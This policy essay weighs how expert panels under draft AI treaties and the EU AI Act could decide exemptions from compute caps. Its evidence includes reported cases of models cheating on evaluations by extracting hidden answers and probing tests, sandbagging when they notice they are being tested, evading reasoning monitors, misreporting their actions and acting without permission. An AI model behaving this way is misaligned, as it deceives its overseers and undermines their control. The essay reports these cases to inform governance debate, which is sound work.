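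An exemption panel would mostly need to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a bank. This is harder to predict than the model's average error, and it can't be inferred from a fall in that error alone. Small trial runs are also of limited use for prediction. Scher reports that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that the benefit of several of the most important techniques depends on the scale of training.

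One recent forecast held up. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and judged that further small improvements on it were unlikely to produce AI that could either automate AI research or copy itself and run outside anyone's control. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed, METR estimated its *50% time horizon* at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The estimate fit the trend, although the plausible range ran from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

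That forecast covered a small step from a model METR had already tested, with no important change in design or training. A company would be more likely to need an exemption for a larger step. Abilities also improve at different rates. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and the blogger thezvi reviewed its safety document in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The review noted a huge jump on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, while OpenAI's biological tests showed very little progress over GPT-6 Astra. A panel extrapolating one general trend would probably have been wrong about at least one of these.

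### Testing a model that already exists

Even after training, experts may be unable to agree on what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, on more than 100 coding tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid programs in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

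METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
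| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

There is a case for each way of treating attempts in which the model cheated. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, so METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring software skill. But if the worry is a model that breaks rules to achieve a goal, finding the hidden answer is also evidence of ability. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, although this treatment seems neutral.

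METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This judgement was reasonable and probably correct, but it rested mainly on the assumption that the new model was not very different from earlier ones, and such reasoning is least reliable for a model that departs from the trend.

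Models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts, had warned in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

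OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra had improved little at biology, but tests by an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Thezvi's best guess is that the model noticed some of the tests and did worse on them than it could have, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The evaluators may instead have tested different skills, and their scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

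The testing company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its tests 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could be a bad sign, because a model may have learned to hide it. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at getting past monitors that read its written reasoning. A low cheating rate could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR thinks testers would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell the difference, and they don't get that access in an ordinary test before release.

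### What OpenAI learned about GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and described it as its most aligned model, meaning the one that best does what people intend. OpenAI had built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that in simulations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack through software that other programs depend on.

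Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI found in tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

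If OpenAI had needed an exemption to train GPT-6.1 Astra, an expert panel would have looked at the previous model, which had a perfect score on OpenAI's test of whether a model stays within its instructions. The panel could reasonably have predicted that Astra would do about as well. That prediction would have been wrong, and the decisive evidence came from testing Astra itself.

The case has limits as a precedent. OpenAI decided not to release a product, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it gives to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The tests do not show that training the model was a mistake. It is not publicly known when in training the problems first appeared, so an earlier review might have caught them.

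Still, the timing of the evidence matters more for a limit on training than for a decision about release. OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1 Astra from the public once it had the results. But if a treaty is meant to keep certain models from existing, evidence that arrives after training is too late, because somebody could already steal, copy or secretly use the model.

### When the facts don't settle the decision

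OpenAI's choices that autumn also show that a finding about a model's risk doesn't determine whether the model is released. The company had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, which a model can reach if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI released the model anyway, with safeguards. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that in October the company gave all paying ChatGPT users on four plans a cheaper model at the same level. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved.

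Someone else with the same test results could have decided the opposite in both cases. Jain said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off, here between a model that keeps working when a task gets hard and one that stops to ask permission. Tests can estimate how often a model oversteps, but they can't determine how many oversteps a faster search for medicines would justify or who should bear the risk.

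An expert's choice of words can hide a judgment about who should bear the risk when the evidence is uncertain. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" critical cyber abilities in Astra. That statement accurately reflected the evidence, but using it to make a decision requires a judgment about who should bear the risk. An exemption panel that called a model "safe" would be making that judgment without saying so.

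### Limits and checkpoints

The strongest reply to these doubts is that a panel may not need to predict everything a model will do, because it could approve a run on conditions that inspectors can check, such as a maximum size, a restricted set of data and an isolated facility. A model trained only on protein structures is very unlikely to learn how to write a persuasive email or attack a bank, however large it is, so a panel can learn much about its abilities by examining its data. This works less well for an assistant that discusses symptoms with patients, because it would have to learn from a wide range of ordinary text and would pick up many other skills from it.

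A panel could also approve a training run in stages. During training, developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model's parameters at a given moment. Suppose a company asks to use 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The panel could approve the first 10^24, then allow each further 10^24 only if tests of the latest checkpoint met conditions set in advance. If a dangerous ability appeared in the third stage, the company would not run the fourth. Testers would also see how the model changed between stages, which could reveal more than a single test at the end.

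Recent experience shows that stopping and restarting a run is practical. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused again after the September incident and resumed once it had cut off its models' internet access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company also paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules. Its doubts about the model therefore affected its work well before the release. Each time, however, OpenAI chose when to stop and what was good enough to continue.

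Checkpoints shorten the stretch of training the panel has to predict, but at each stage it still has to judge what the next 10^24 operations will add. An unfinished model may also look weaker than it is, because developers often wait until near the end to train it to use tools and carry out long tasks. To get a fair result, testers would have to give each checkpoint some of that training, which takes time and money. A two-week review halfway through a 30-day run would lengthen it by almost half, and the company would press for a quick answer while its chips stood idle. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use can do so at a checkpoint too. A checkpoint that fails still exists, so inspectors would have to secure it or watch the company delete it.

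### How this compares with a fumigant

MBTOC sometimes relied on governments' claims that no alternative would work, and AI testers depend on applicants in much the same way. METR could examine GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning only because OpenAI agreed, and the contract gave OpenAI's lawyers and press office the right to review the report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat such a test as formal oversight. A treaty could reduce this dependence by giving its panel a legal right of access.

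The remaining differences are harder to fix. Researchers can test a substitute fumigant before the panel reports, but they can't test a model that hasn't been trained yet. Soil worms also behave the same whether or not a scientist is watching, while a model may not. If MBTOC was wrong about a crop, the grower lost part of a harvest or some extra gas entered the atmosphere, and the committee could correct the error when the country applied again the next year. A trained model still exists after its exemption expires, and anyone with a copy can keep using it.

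An AI panel could verify chips more easily than MBTOC could verify stocks of methyl bromide, some of which users may never have reported. Inspectors with access to a data centre could count its chips in a day. But when asked whether a large general-purpose model would have dangerous abilities, the panel would often have to answer, as MBTOC sometimes did, that it was "unable to assess". A government that received this answer from MBTOC could usually send more data, but an AI applicant may have none to send until it has trained the model.

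## Who would decide AI exemptions under draft treaties and existing law

If experts often cannot tell before training what a model will do, somebody else has to decide whether to take the risk. The two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) share a compute cap, but the earlier one gives that decision to a council of governments, while the later one gives it to a technical body whose decisions the United States or China can veto.

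### Why the draft changed

The earlier version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is an undated web page that accompanies the book published in September 2025. The treaty text existed by August 2025, when the speaker in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* presented it and warned that the content might change in a forthcoming paper. Scher and colleagues published the paper on 18 November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings the following July. MIRI calls the web version a starting point and says that its authors, who are not policy experts, may have made "some foolish mistakes".

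The change was made mainly because a strong central agency requires more trust between governments, as MIRI had already conceded in its notes to the web version. Some governments might refuse to give an international organisation that much authority, or might suspect that its most powerful members controlled it. In the same notes, MIRI described an alternative that began with the United States and China checking on each other. The November draft adopts this idea. Its authors have described the change as a move from a highly centralised authority to a body that helps states coordinate, while the two leading powers do most of the checking with their own intelligence services. The new rule on exemptions seems to follow from that structure rather than from any new view of how well experts decide.

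### A request under the web version

Suppose a company wants to use 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the cap, to train a model that helps discover medicines. The web version of MIRI's draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a technical staff under a Director-General. Under *Article III*, the agency's Executive Council would have 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold permanent seats, and the other ten members would be elected for two years, with seats spread across the world's regions.

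The draft lists medical technology and safety evaluations among the fields eligible for exemptions. Its wording is unclear, but on the stricter reading, the Director-General must first judge that the company's project is safe. Two-thirds of the Council must then approve the exemption. If all 15 governments take part, that means ten must agree and any six can block it. No country has a veto, so the Council could grant the exemption even if the United States and China both objected, which neither government seems likely to accept.

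The required number of votes could also be smaller. Ten members make a quorum, so seven governments would be enough if the rule means two-thirds of those voting, which the draft does not specify. The draft's general article on voting requires a two-thirds vote only to appoint or recall the Director-General, and a simple majority for everything else. The special rule on exemptions presumably prevails over that article, but a government that lost a vote could dispute this.

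The Director-General's judgement is also less independent than it looks. A coalition with enough votes to grant an exemption also has enough to dismiss a Director-General who won't call the project safe and appoint one who will. The safety judgement can therefore stop an applicant with moderate support, but not one that two-thirds of the Council is determined to exempt. The four-year term is renewable once, so a Director-General hoping for a second term would have a further reason not to upset ten governments.

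Raising the cap would take fewer votes than exempting one company from it. The Director-General can propose a new threshold, and if the Council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority of those voting can accept it. If all 15 governments vote, eight could let every company train at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but ten would have to agree to let a single company do so. The Director-General would have to make the proposal, which is some protection, but requiring more votes for the smaller risk is probably an oversight.

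The procedure is lighter for runs below the cap, and runs under 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the company's government must report the run in advance, hand over the training code and give the agency supervised access to the data. Under the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treaty, the run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. This resembles the 60-day rule for seabed plans but is much weaker, because the agency can keep extending the deadline by sending a notice every month or so. A government can appeal if the delay becomes excessive.

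### The same request under the November draft

In the November draft, the technical staff belong to a Coalition Technical Body, again under a Director-General. According to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary*, the Council starts with only the United States and China and acts by unanimous consent.

The technical body could authorise the medicines company's training run without a favourable vote, and the authorisation would stand unless the United States or China objected. This resembles the seabed rule in form, but its effect is nearly the opposite, because either government alone could always stop a run that the experts support.

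The clause on exemptions sets no deadline for a veto and doesn't require a government to give reasons. A company could receive its authorisation, rent the chips and then lose the authorisation because of a quarrel over tariffs. But if the technical body refuses a request, the draft gives the Council no express power to grant it. Two governments that wanted the training run to go ahead could recall the Director-General or amend the agreement, but they would have to act together and fairly openly.

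Political control is tighter still for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing before it starts. Either side can withhold approval or ask for changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. A start-up in either country training a fairly modest model would therefore need the signature of an official from the other. In one copy of the November draft, the article requiring approval is directly followed by a note from the web version that still defends "reporting but not approval" for runs of this size. Another copy leaves that sentence out.

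The draft requires inspectors' signatures only for training runs up to its cap of 10^24 FLOP. An exempted run above the cap needs only the technical body's "oversight", which the draft does not describe. Read literally, the company needs two signatures to train at 5 × 10^23 FLOP but none to train at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Each government could still veto the larger run in the Council. But a diplomat knows less about a training run than an inspector who has just read the code, so the drafters probably meant to require inspectors' signatures for both.

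Companies that adapt existing models face a lower limit. In both versions, any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as *post-training*, which is capped at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A hospital group that wanted to retrain one of these with 2 × 10^23 FLOP would need an exemption, even though its run would be far smaller than some allowed for new models.

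The table compares the two versions.

| | Web version | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 governments | The United States and China at first |
| Exemption above the cap | Two-thirds vote | Technical body grants it, but one member can veto |
| Run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approved if the agency stays silent for 30 days | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
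| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | Two-thirds vote | Consent of every member |
| Keeping an emergency change to the cap beyond 30 days | Majority of those voting | Consent of every member |
| Who sees the details of a declared run | The agency, unless it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Who pays | All parties | Members of the Council |

### What a veto can block

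For exemptions, the veto in the November draft favours caution, because either government can keep the ban in place. But the veto covers all of the technical body's decisions, including orders for a company to pause when monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour in a model. Read literally, the draft lets the United States veto a pause at an American company. China could complain, but the Council also arbitrates disputes, and its only members would be China and the United States.

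The same problem affects the cap. The Director-General can lower it at once if waiting would be dangerous, for example because a new technique lets developers get far more ability from the same computation. The lower cap lapses after 30 days unless both governments agree to keep it. Adding a few words to limit the veto to decisions that permit more training would avoid this.

Both governments must also agree on who becomes Director-General. Either could therefore block an appointment, as the United States did at the WTO. A vacancy would probably delay exemptions while the ban stayed in force, so a government that wanted more training would gain little from it directly. But nobody could lower the cap in an emergency, and as training methods improved, the existing cap would allow increasingly capable models.

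Other countries lose most from the change. Under the web version, France would have a permanent seat on the Council, and Canada could be elected to one. Under the November draft, a French or Canadian company would depend on a technical body whose budget the United States and China set and fund, and on neither country objecting. The Council may invite other countries to join its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they would not vote. MIRI expects other states to join the agreement later, and the text allows for more seats on the Council. Adding members would make the Council fairer, but each would have a veto, so exemptions would be harder to get.

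Applicants would also have to give up some secrecy. The web version keeps the details of declared runs inside the agency unless it finds a violation. The November draft would have the technical body share them with the US and Chinese governments so that each can check them. That makes cheating harder, but a company with Chinese or American rivals may hesitate to show its methods to both governments, even though inspectors would not be allowed to take data away. Some companies might prefer to train a smaller model that needs no permission.

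### Deciding when the limits end

The November draft is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Its suggested conditions for lifting the limits include years of success in alignment research, an established consensus that the methods work, and strong protection against misuse. Experts would have to judge most of these, but no expert body has the job of certifying them. According to MIRI, the technical body can update most definitions, subject to the veto, while any fundamental change needs an amendment that the whole Council accepts. A conference reviews the agreement every three years. Either government could keep the ban even if every alignment researcher agreed that the danger had passed, and the two governments together could end it without any researcher's agreement.

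Until then, exemptions may matter most for safety research itself. Critics of a long halt argue that researchers learn faster by studying more capable models, and that a ban on training them would slow the work that is supposed to end the ban. One answer is that researchers could ask the international body for more computing power, and a panel of independent scientists could confirm that their experiments needed it. This is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a clause that the drafts cover in only two sentences. A request to train a powerful model in order to study how to control it would be harder to judge than a request to train a medical tool, because the experiment would study the danger itself.

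### Safety institutes with the power to stop a run

A treaty could allow large training runs under supervision instead of banning them and exempting some. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a compute threshold above which developers must accept audits of their models, information security and how they run their organisations. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and several other countries already have such institutes, so the network would take less work to set up than MIRI's agency.

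The medicines company would not need an exemption under this treaty, because crossing the threshold would bring scrutiny rather than a ban. The experts would also have more power than in either MIRI draft, because the institutes themselves would have the authority to stop a run. But they might not be fully independent. Staff who work for a ministry may find it hard to halt a project that their own minister has praised. The network would also need a rule for cases where the British institute wanted a pause and the American one did not.

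The treaties also differ on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Doubt counts against the company under a ban with exemptions, but can easily count in its favour under a treaty that lets institutes stop a run for unacceptable risk. The researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues disagree about which is right. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous, and suggests tests designed for that purpose, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. He points out that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. Proof of danger is therefore harder to get, and a body that had to wait for it would seldom order a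 pause. Requiring proof of safety is also difficult, as Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

### Exempting a laboratory instead of a project

An earlier and simpler proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban the development of AI systems above a compute threshold and provide for later negotiations on an international agency to enforce the ban. Scholefield and colleagues report that the cap would be 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of MIRI's, and that member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap.

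The level of the cap determines how many exemption requests there would be. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed performs 10^21 FLOP in about a month, so the lower cap would apply to university groups and small companies as well as the largest developers. A political body could perhaps debate a dozen requests a year. If it received thousands, it would have to delegate nearly all of them to officials, regardless of whom the treaty named as the decision-maker.

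Some proposals avoid individual requests by giving one institution a standing exemption. Miotti and Wasil have also proposed a multinational consortium that would develop models above 10^24 FLOP. Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty would reserve work above 10^23 FLOP for a joint safety laboratory and prohibit everything above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, even for the laboratory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also suggest a joint laboratory, but define its remit by risk level instead of FLOP. Above the highest risk level, nobody could develop a model until adequate safeguards existed.

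As with the smallpox virus, only named laboratories could do the work. Companies would no longer compete for permission, and inspectors would have only one site to watch. But somebody would still have to approve each of the laboratory's experiments, and the best-qualified scientists might well be its own staff or people who hoped to work there. Governments would also have to agree on who could use the resulting models, which could be harder than agreeing on any one training run.

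### Relief from duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already contains a procedure that resembles an exemption, although the Act does not ban large training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's cap, poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market or society at large. The developer of such a model has the extra duties of testing it, reducing the risks found, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. According to MIRI, about 30 models had passed that threshold by 2025.

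Under Article 52 of the Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception because the model's specific characteristics mean it does not pose systemic risk. The Commission decides, and if it rejects the argument, the model stays in the category and the extra duties apply. The developer can still train and sell the model, so the decision matters much less than it would under MIRI's drafts.

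As with lead chromates, the applicant has to make its case. The developers with the best arguments may not need to apply, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires it to perform a wide range of tasks, and a model trained only on protein structures probably wouldn't meet it. That leaves the developers of broad models, whose abilities are the hardest to rule out.

Independent experts have a limited part in this. Article 52 does not require the Commission to consult them before it accepts or rejects a developer's argument. Under Article 90, however, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model should be classified as systemic-risk but isn't. The panel must describe the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate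 the model itself, but it doesn't have to. A developer cannot rely on the panel's approval to escape the duties.

EU courts could hold the Commission to a stricter standard than the text suggests. A developer could sue if the Commission rejected its argument, and so could a member state that thought the Commission had accepted a weak argument. If the judges took the same approach as in the lead chromates case, the Commission would need solid evidence before agreeing that a large general-purpose model posed no systemic risk.

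### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations also has an expert body on AI, but it does not judge individual models. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. They publish a summary report each year, which the resolution requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In that respect the panel is closer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published climate research, than to the committee that recommended tonnages of methyl bromide.

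A treaty could ask such a panel to review the level of a cap or the general criteria for exemptions, since yearly reports are frequent enough for that. Individual requests would need a different body, with access to code, data and partly trained models, and enough staff to answer within weeks. Some of the panel's members may be suited to this work, but under its mandate they have no right to see a company's files and no power to decide requests.

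## Should AI exemption decisions be bound by expert findings?

Even if a treaty created an expert panel that could read a company's code, test its partly trained models and report its findings within weeks, the drafters would still have to decide whether governments could overrule the panel. Few writers on AI have discussed exemptions directly, but several have said who should be able to stop a large training run, and much of their reasoning also applies to exemptions.

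*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) goes furthest towards binding findings. It proposes safeguards for a single American government project to build AI that matches people at most mental work. A Board of technical experts could refuse any training run at a new compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues would oblige governments to pause a model whenever safety institutes found its risk unacceptable. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want an independent supervisor inside each large AI company who could stop training runs above a set size. (Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in the matter.)

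*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers the related question of when to raise a compute cap, and leaves the final decision to governments. An expert organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap, but the parties would have to agree to them.

### Reasons to bind governments

If expert findings were binding, governments could not trade exemptions for other favors. Otherwise, a government might support a rival's training run in return for lower tariffs, or an ally's because it will need the ally's vote next year. Direct evidence of such deals is scarce, since governments have no reason to announce them, but the incentive is clear. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet a treaty's conditions regardless of what the conditions were meant to achieve, and thinks others may try to keep a ban in place after safe development becomes possible.

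However, the pressure would then move to the experts, much as national interests influenced the Clean Development Mechanism's specialised board. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it" to whoever defines and measures the trigger. They draw on principal–agent theory, which studies the problems that arise when one party acts for another and knows things the other cannot observe. A supervisor depends on the company for information, and qualified people have often worked for an AI company or soon will. They suggest remedies including a fund that all the companies pay into, fixed terms, and a waiting period before a supervisor can join a company. With those protections, a panel would probably be harder to bargain with than a council of governments, because it has no tariffs or votes to trade.

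Irreversibility is a stronger argument. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive most catastrophes AI might cause, but not a system that could permanently take power from people. If governments wrongly exempted such a system, they could not correct the mistake the next year, as they could with methyl bromide.

But this is a reason to make exemptions hard to get, not a reason to let experts grant them. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. A panel whose clearances were final could make the same irreversible mistake as a council, and governments could not stop it. The argument therefore supports making the panel's refusals binding and leaving its clearances open to a veto.

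Predictable rules may also discourage weak requests. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, an economic model of how organisations make mistakes, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) point out that which projects people propose depends partly on their chances of approval. A company may not spend months preparing an unsafe plan if it knows that the panel will probably refuse it and that no minister can overrule the panel.

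Binding decisions to expert findings works only if companies can predict what the panel will find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises existing risk thresholds for relying on phrases too vague to enforce consistently, such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons. Two panels could apply that phrase to the same model and disagree. More precise criteria would make findings easier to predict, but the criteria would also be easier to game. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose measures of their own and expect companies to game them as soon as the measures matter.

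### Reasons to leave the decision to governments

The science may be too immature for expert findings to be binding. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody has published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds for when an advanced model's risks become severe, although governments made this a goal at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. If a treaty had made METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol binding, the outcome could have depended on the rule for counting cheating.

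Governments don't have better science than the panel, though. A council that overrules an uncertain panel improves the decision only if it knows something the panel doesn't, or has a good reason to weigh the risks differently. Weak evidence is a reason to distrust clearances, to let the panel reopen its findings when better tests become available, and perhaps to allow very few exemptions, but it is not by itself a reason to give the decision to people who know less.

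The objection that acceptable risk is a political choice is harder to answer. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that in the United States, elected representatives, regulators and experts have largely settled safety thresholds for dangerous systems through democratic deliberation, but that AI technologists now seek to set them alone. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". Under those terms, an expert finding would be necessary to lift the ban but not enough.

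One reply is that politicians can choose the acceptable risk in advance and leave experts to apply it. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, and engineers can estimate whether a design meets that goal. For AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved how to define acceptable risk in a way that relates to actual harm. A treaty could state a number, but a panel could not yet say with any confidence whether a training run met it, so the panel would still make much of the political choice through its assumptions.

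*Safety Features* tries to limit this problem by confining its Board to technical safety. It cites a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which warned that mixing risk assessment with value judgements can distort people's view of the risk and make the assessment less credible. But *Safety Features* concedes that there is no clear line between the two, because worry about falling behind a rival could influence how much risk the experts tolerate.

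Experts are also not accountable to the people they put at risk, and whoever selects them can influence their findings. *Safety Features* reports that published machine-learning researchers give lower estimates of the risk than people who work directly on safety. It also cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk. Those who knew the concepts saw the risk differently from those who did not.

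The available experts are also concentrated in a few regions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists. Of the 211 whose region it lists, 43% were in North America, 36% in Europe, 8% in Asia and 1% in Africa. China could reasonably object to binding findings from a panel with that regional makeup.

Governments are not very accountable here either. A Kenyan harmed by an American model could not vote out either of the two governments on the Council in MIRI's November draft. A treaty can make experts answerable by requiring them to publish reasons, hear appeals and declare their interests. It can also set rules for appointing them. For example, the president nominates and the Senate confirms the members of the American board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. The board has up to five members, and no more than three may belong to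 one party. Still, experts who must explain their decisions but face no consequences for bad ones are only partly accountable. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this distinction from research on public accountability.

Finally, powerful states may refuse to join or may leave. Finke thinks governments would see an expert council's control over a compute cap as a loss of sovereignty, because they might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more or less cautious overall. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on devices that would enforce agreed rules on AI chips, considers giving every major state a veto over AI development. It also says major states would probably not accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

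States can leave advisory systems too, and India suspended the Indus treaty after an armed attack, not an adverse expert finding. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. That gives the other parties some time to respond. Another option is to leave the decisions to national regulators. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that these regulators may soon have to approve large training runs in advance, and explores how an international agency could monitor them. States would find this easier to accept, but a regulator may find it hard to refuse its own country's leading company.

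### An invented example: 200 requests

In a hypothetical example, a panel receives 200 requests, 40 unsafe and 160 safe. It misjudges 10% of each group, so it clears 4 unsafe requests and refuses 16 safe ones. In total it clears 148 requests (144 safe, 4 unsafe) and refuses 52 (16 safe, 36 unsafe).

Suppose governments know nothing the panel doesn't, so any change they make to its decisions is random. Under the advisory rule in this example, they grant half of the requests the panel refused and all of those it cleared. Under required clearance, they refuse a quarter of the requests the panel cleared.

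| Rule | Unsafe runs allowed | Safe runs refused | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 4 | 16 | 4*r* + 16 |
| Advisory | 22 | 8 | 22*r* + 8 |
| Required clearance | 3 | 52 | 3*r* + 52 |

The last column uses the *harm ratio*, *r*, which is the harm from allowing one unsafe run divided by the harm from refusing one safe run. If *r* is 10, allowing one unsafe run is as bad as refusing ten safe ones.

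The advisory rule beats final findings when 22*r* + 8 is less than 4*r* + 16, which means *r* is below 8/18, or about 0.44. Required clearance beats final findings when 3*r* + 52 is less than 4*r* + 16, which means *r* is above 36. Final findings are the best of these three rules when *r* is between those two values.

At both extremes, though, a blanket rule does better than the governments' votes. At a ratio of 100, the total harm is 416 under final findings and 352 under required clearance, but refusing all 200 requests would reduce it to 160. Above 36, the requests the panel clears are on balance not worth granting, so refusing a random quarter of them is better than refusing none, and refusing them all is better still. Below 0.44, even the requests the panel rejects are on balance worth granting, so granting every request beats the advisory rule. Random political decisions are therefore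 never the best choice. A vote can be justified only if governments bring information, or if the parties want to decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

The rules also differ in how much they deter unsafe requests, which in this example succeed 55% of the time under the advisory rule, 10% under final findings and 7.5% under required clearance. However, the random refusals under required clearance also reduce the success rate of safe requests from 90% to 67.5%, so that rule could discourage honest applicants more than dangerous ones.

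A 10% error rate is probably optimistic for predictions about models that haven't been trained yet. If the panel made mistakes on 40% of each group, its answers would be worth following only if an unsafe run did between about 2.7 and 6 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. Below that range it would be better to grant every request, and above it to refuse every request. At a 50% error rate, the range disappears. If an unsafe run did 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a safe one, and the panel still refused a tenth of the safe requests, it would have to clear fewer than about 1 in 280 unsafe requests before its clearances were worth acting on. Anyone who thinks the harm is that large and the tests can't meet that standard should oppose all exemptions, whoever decides them.

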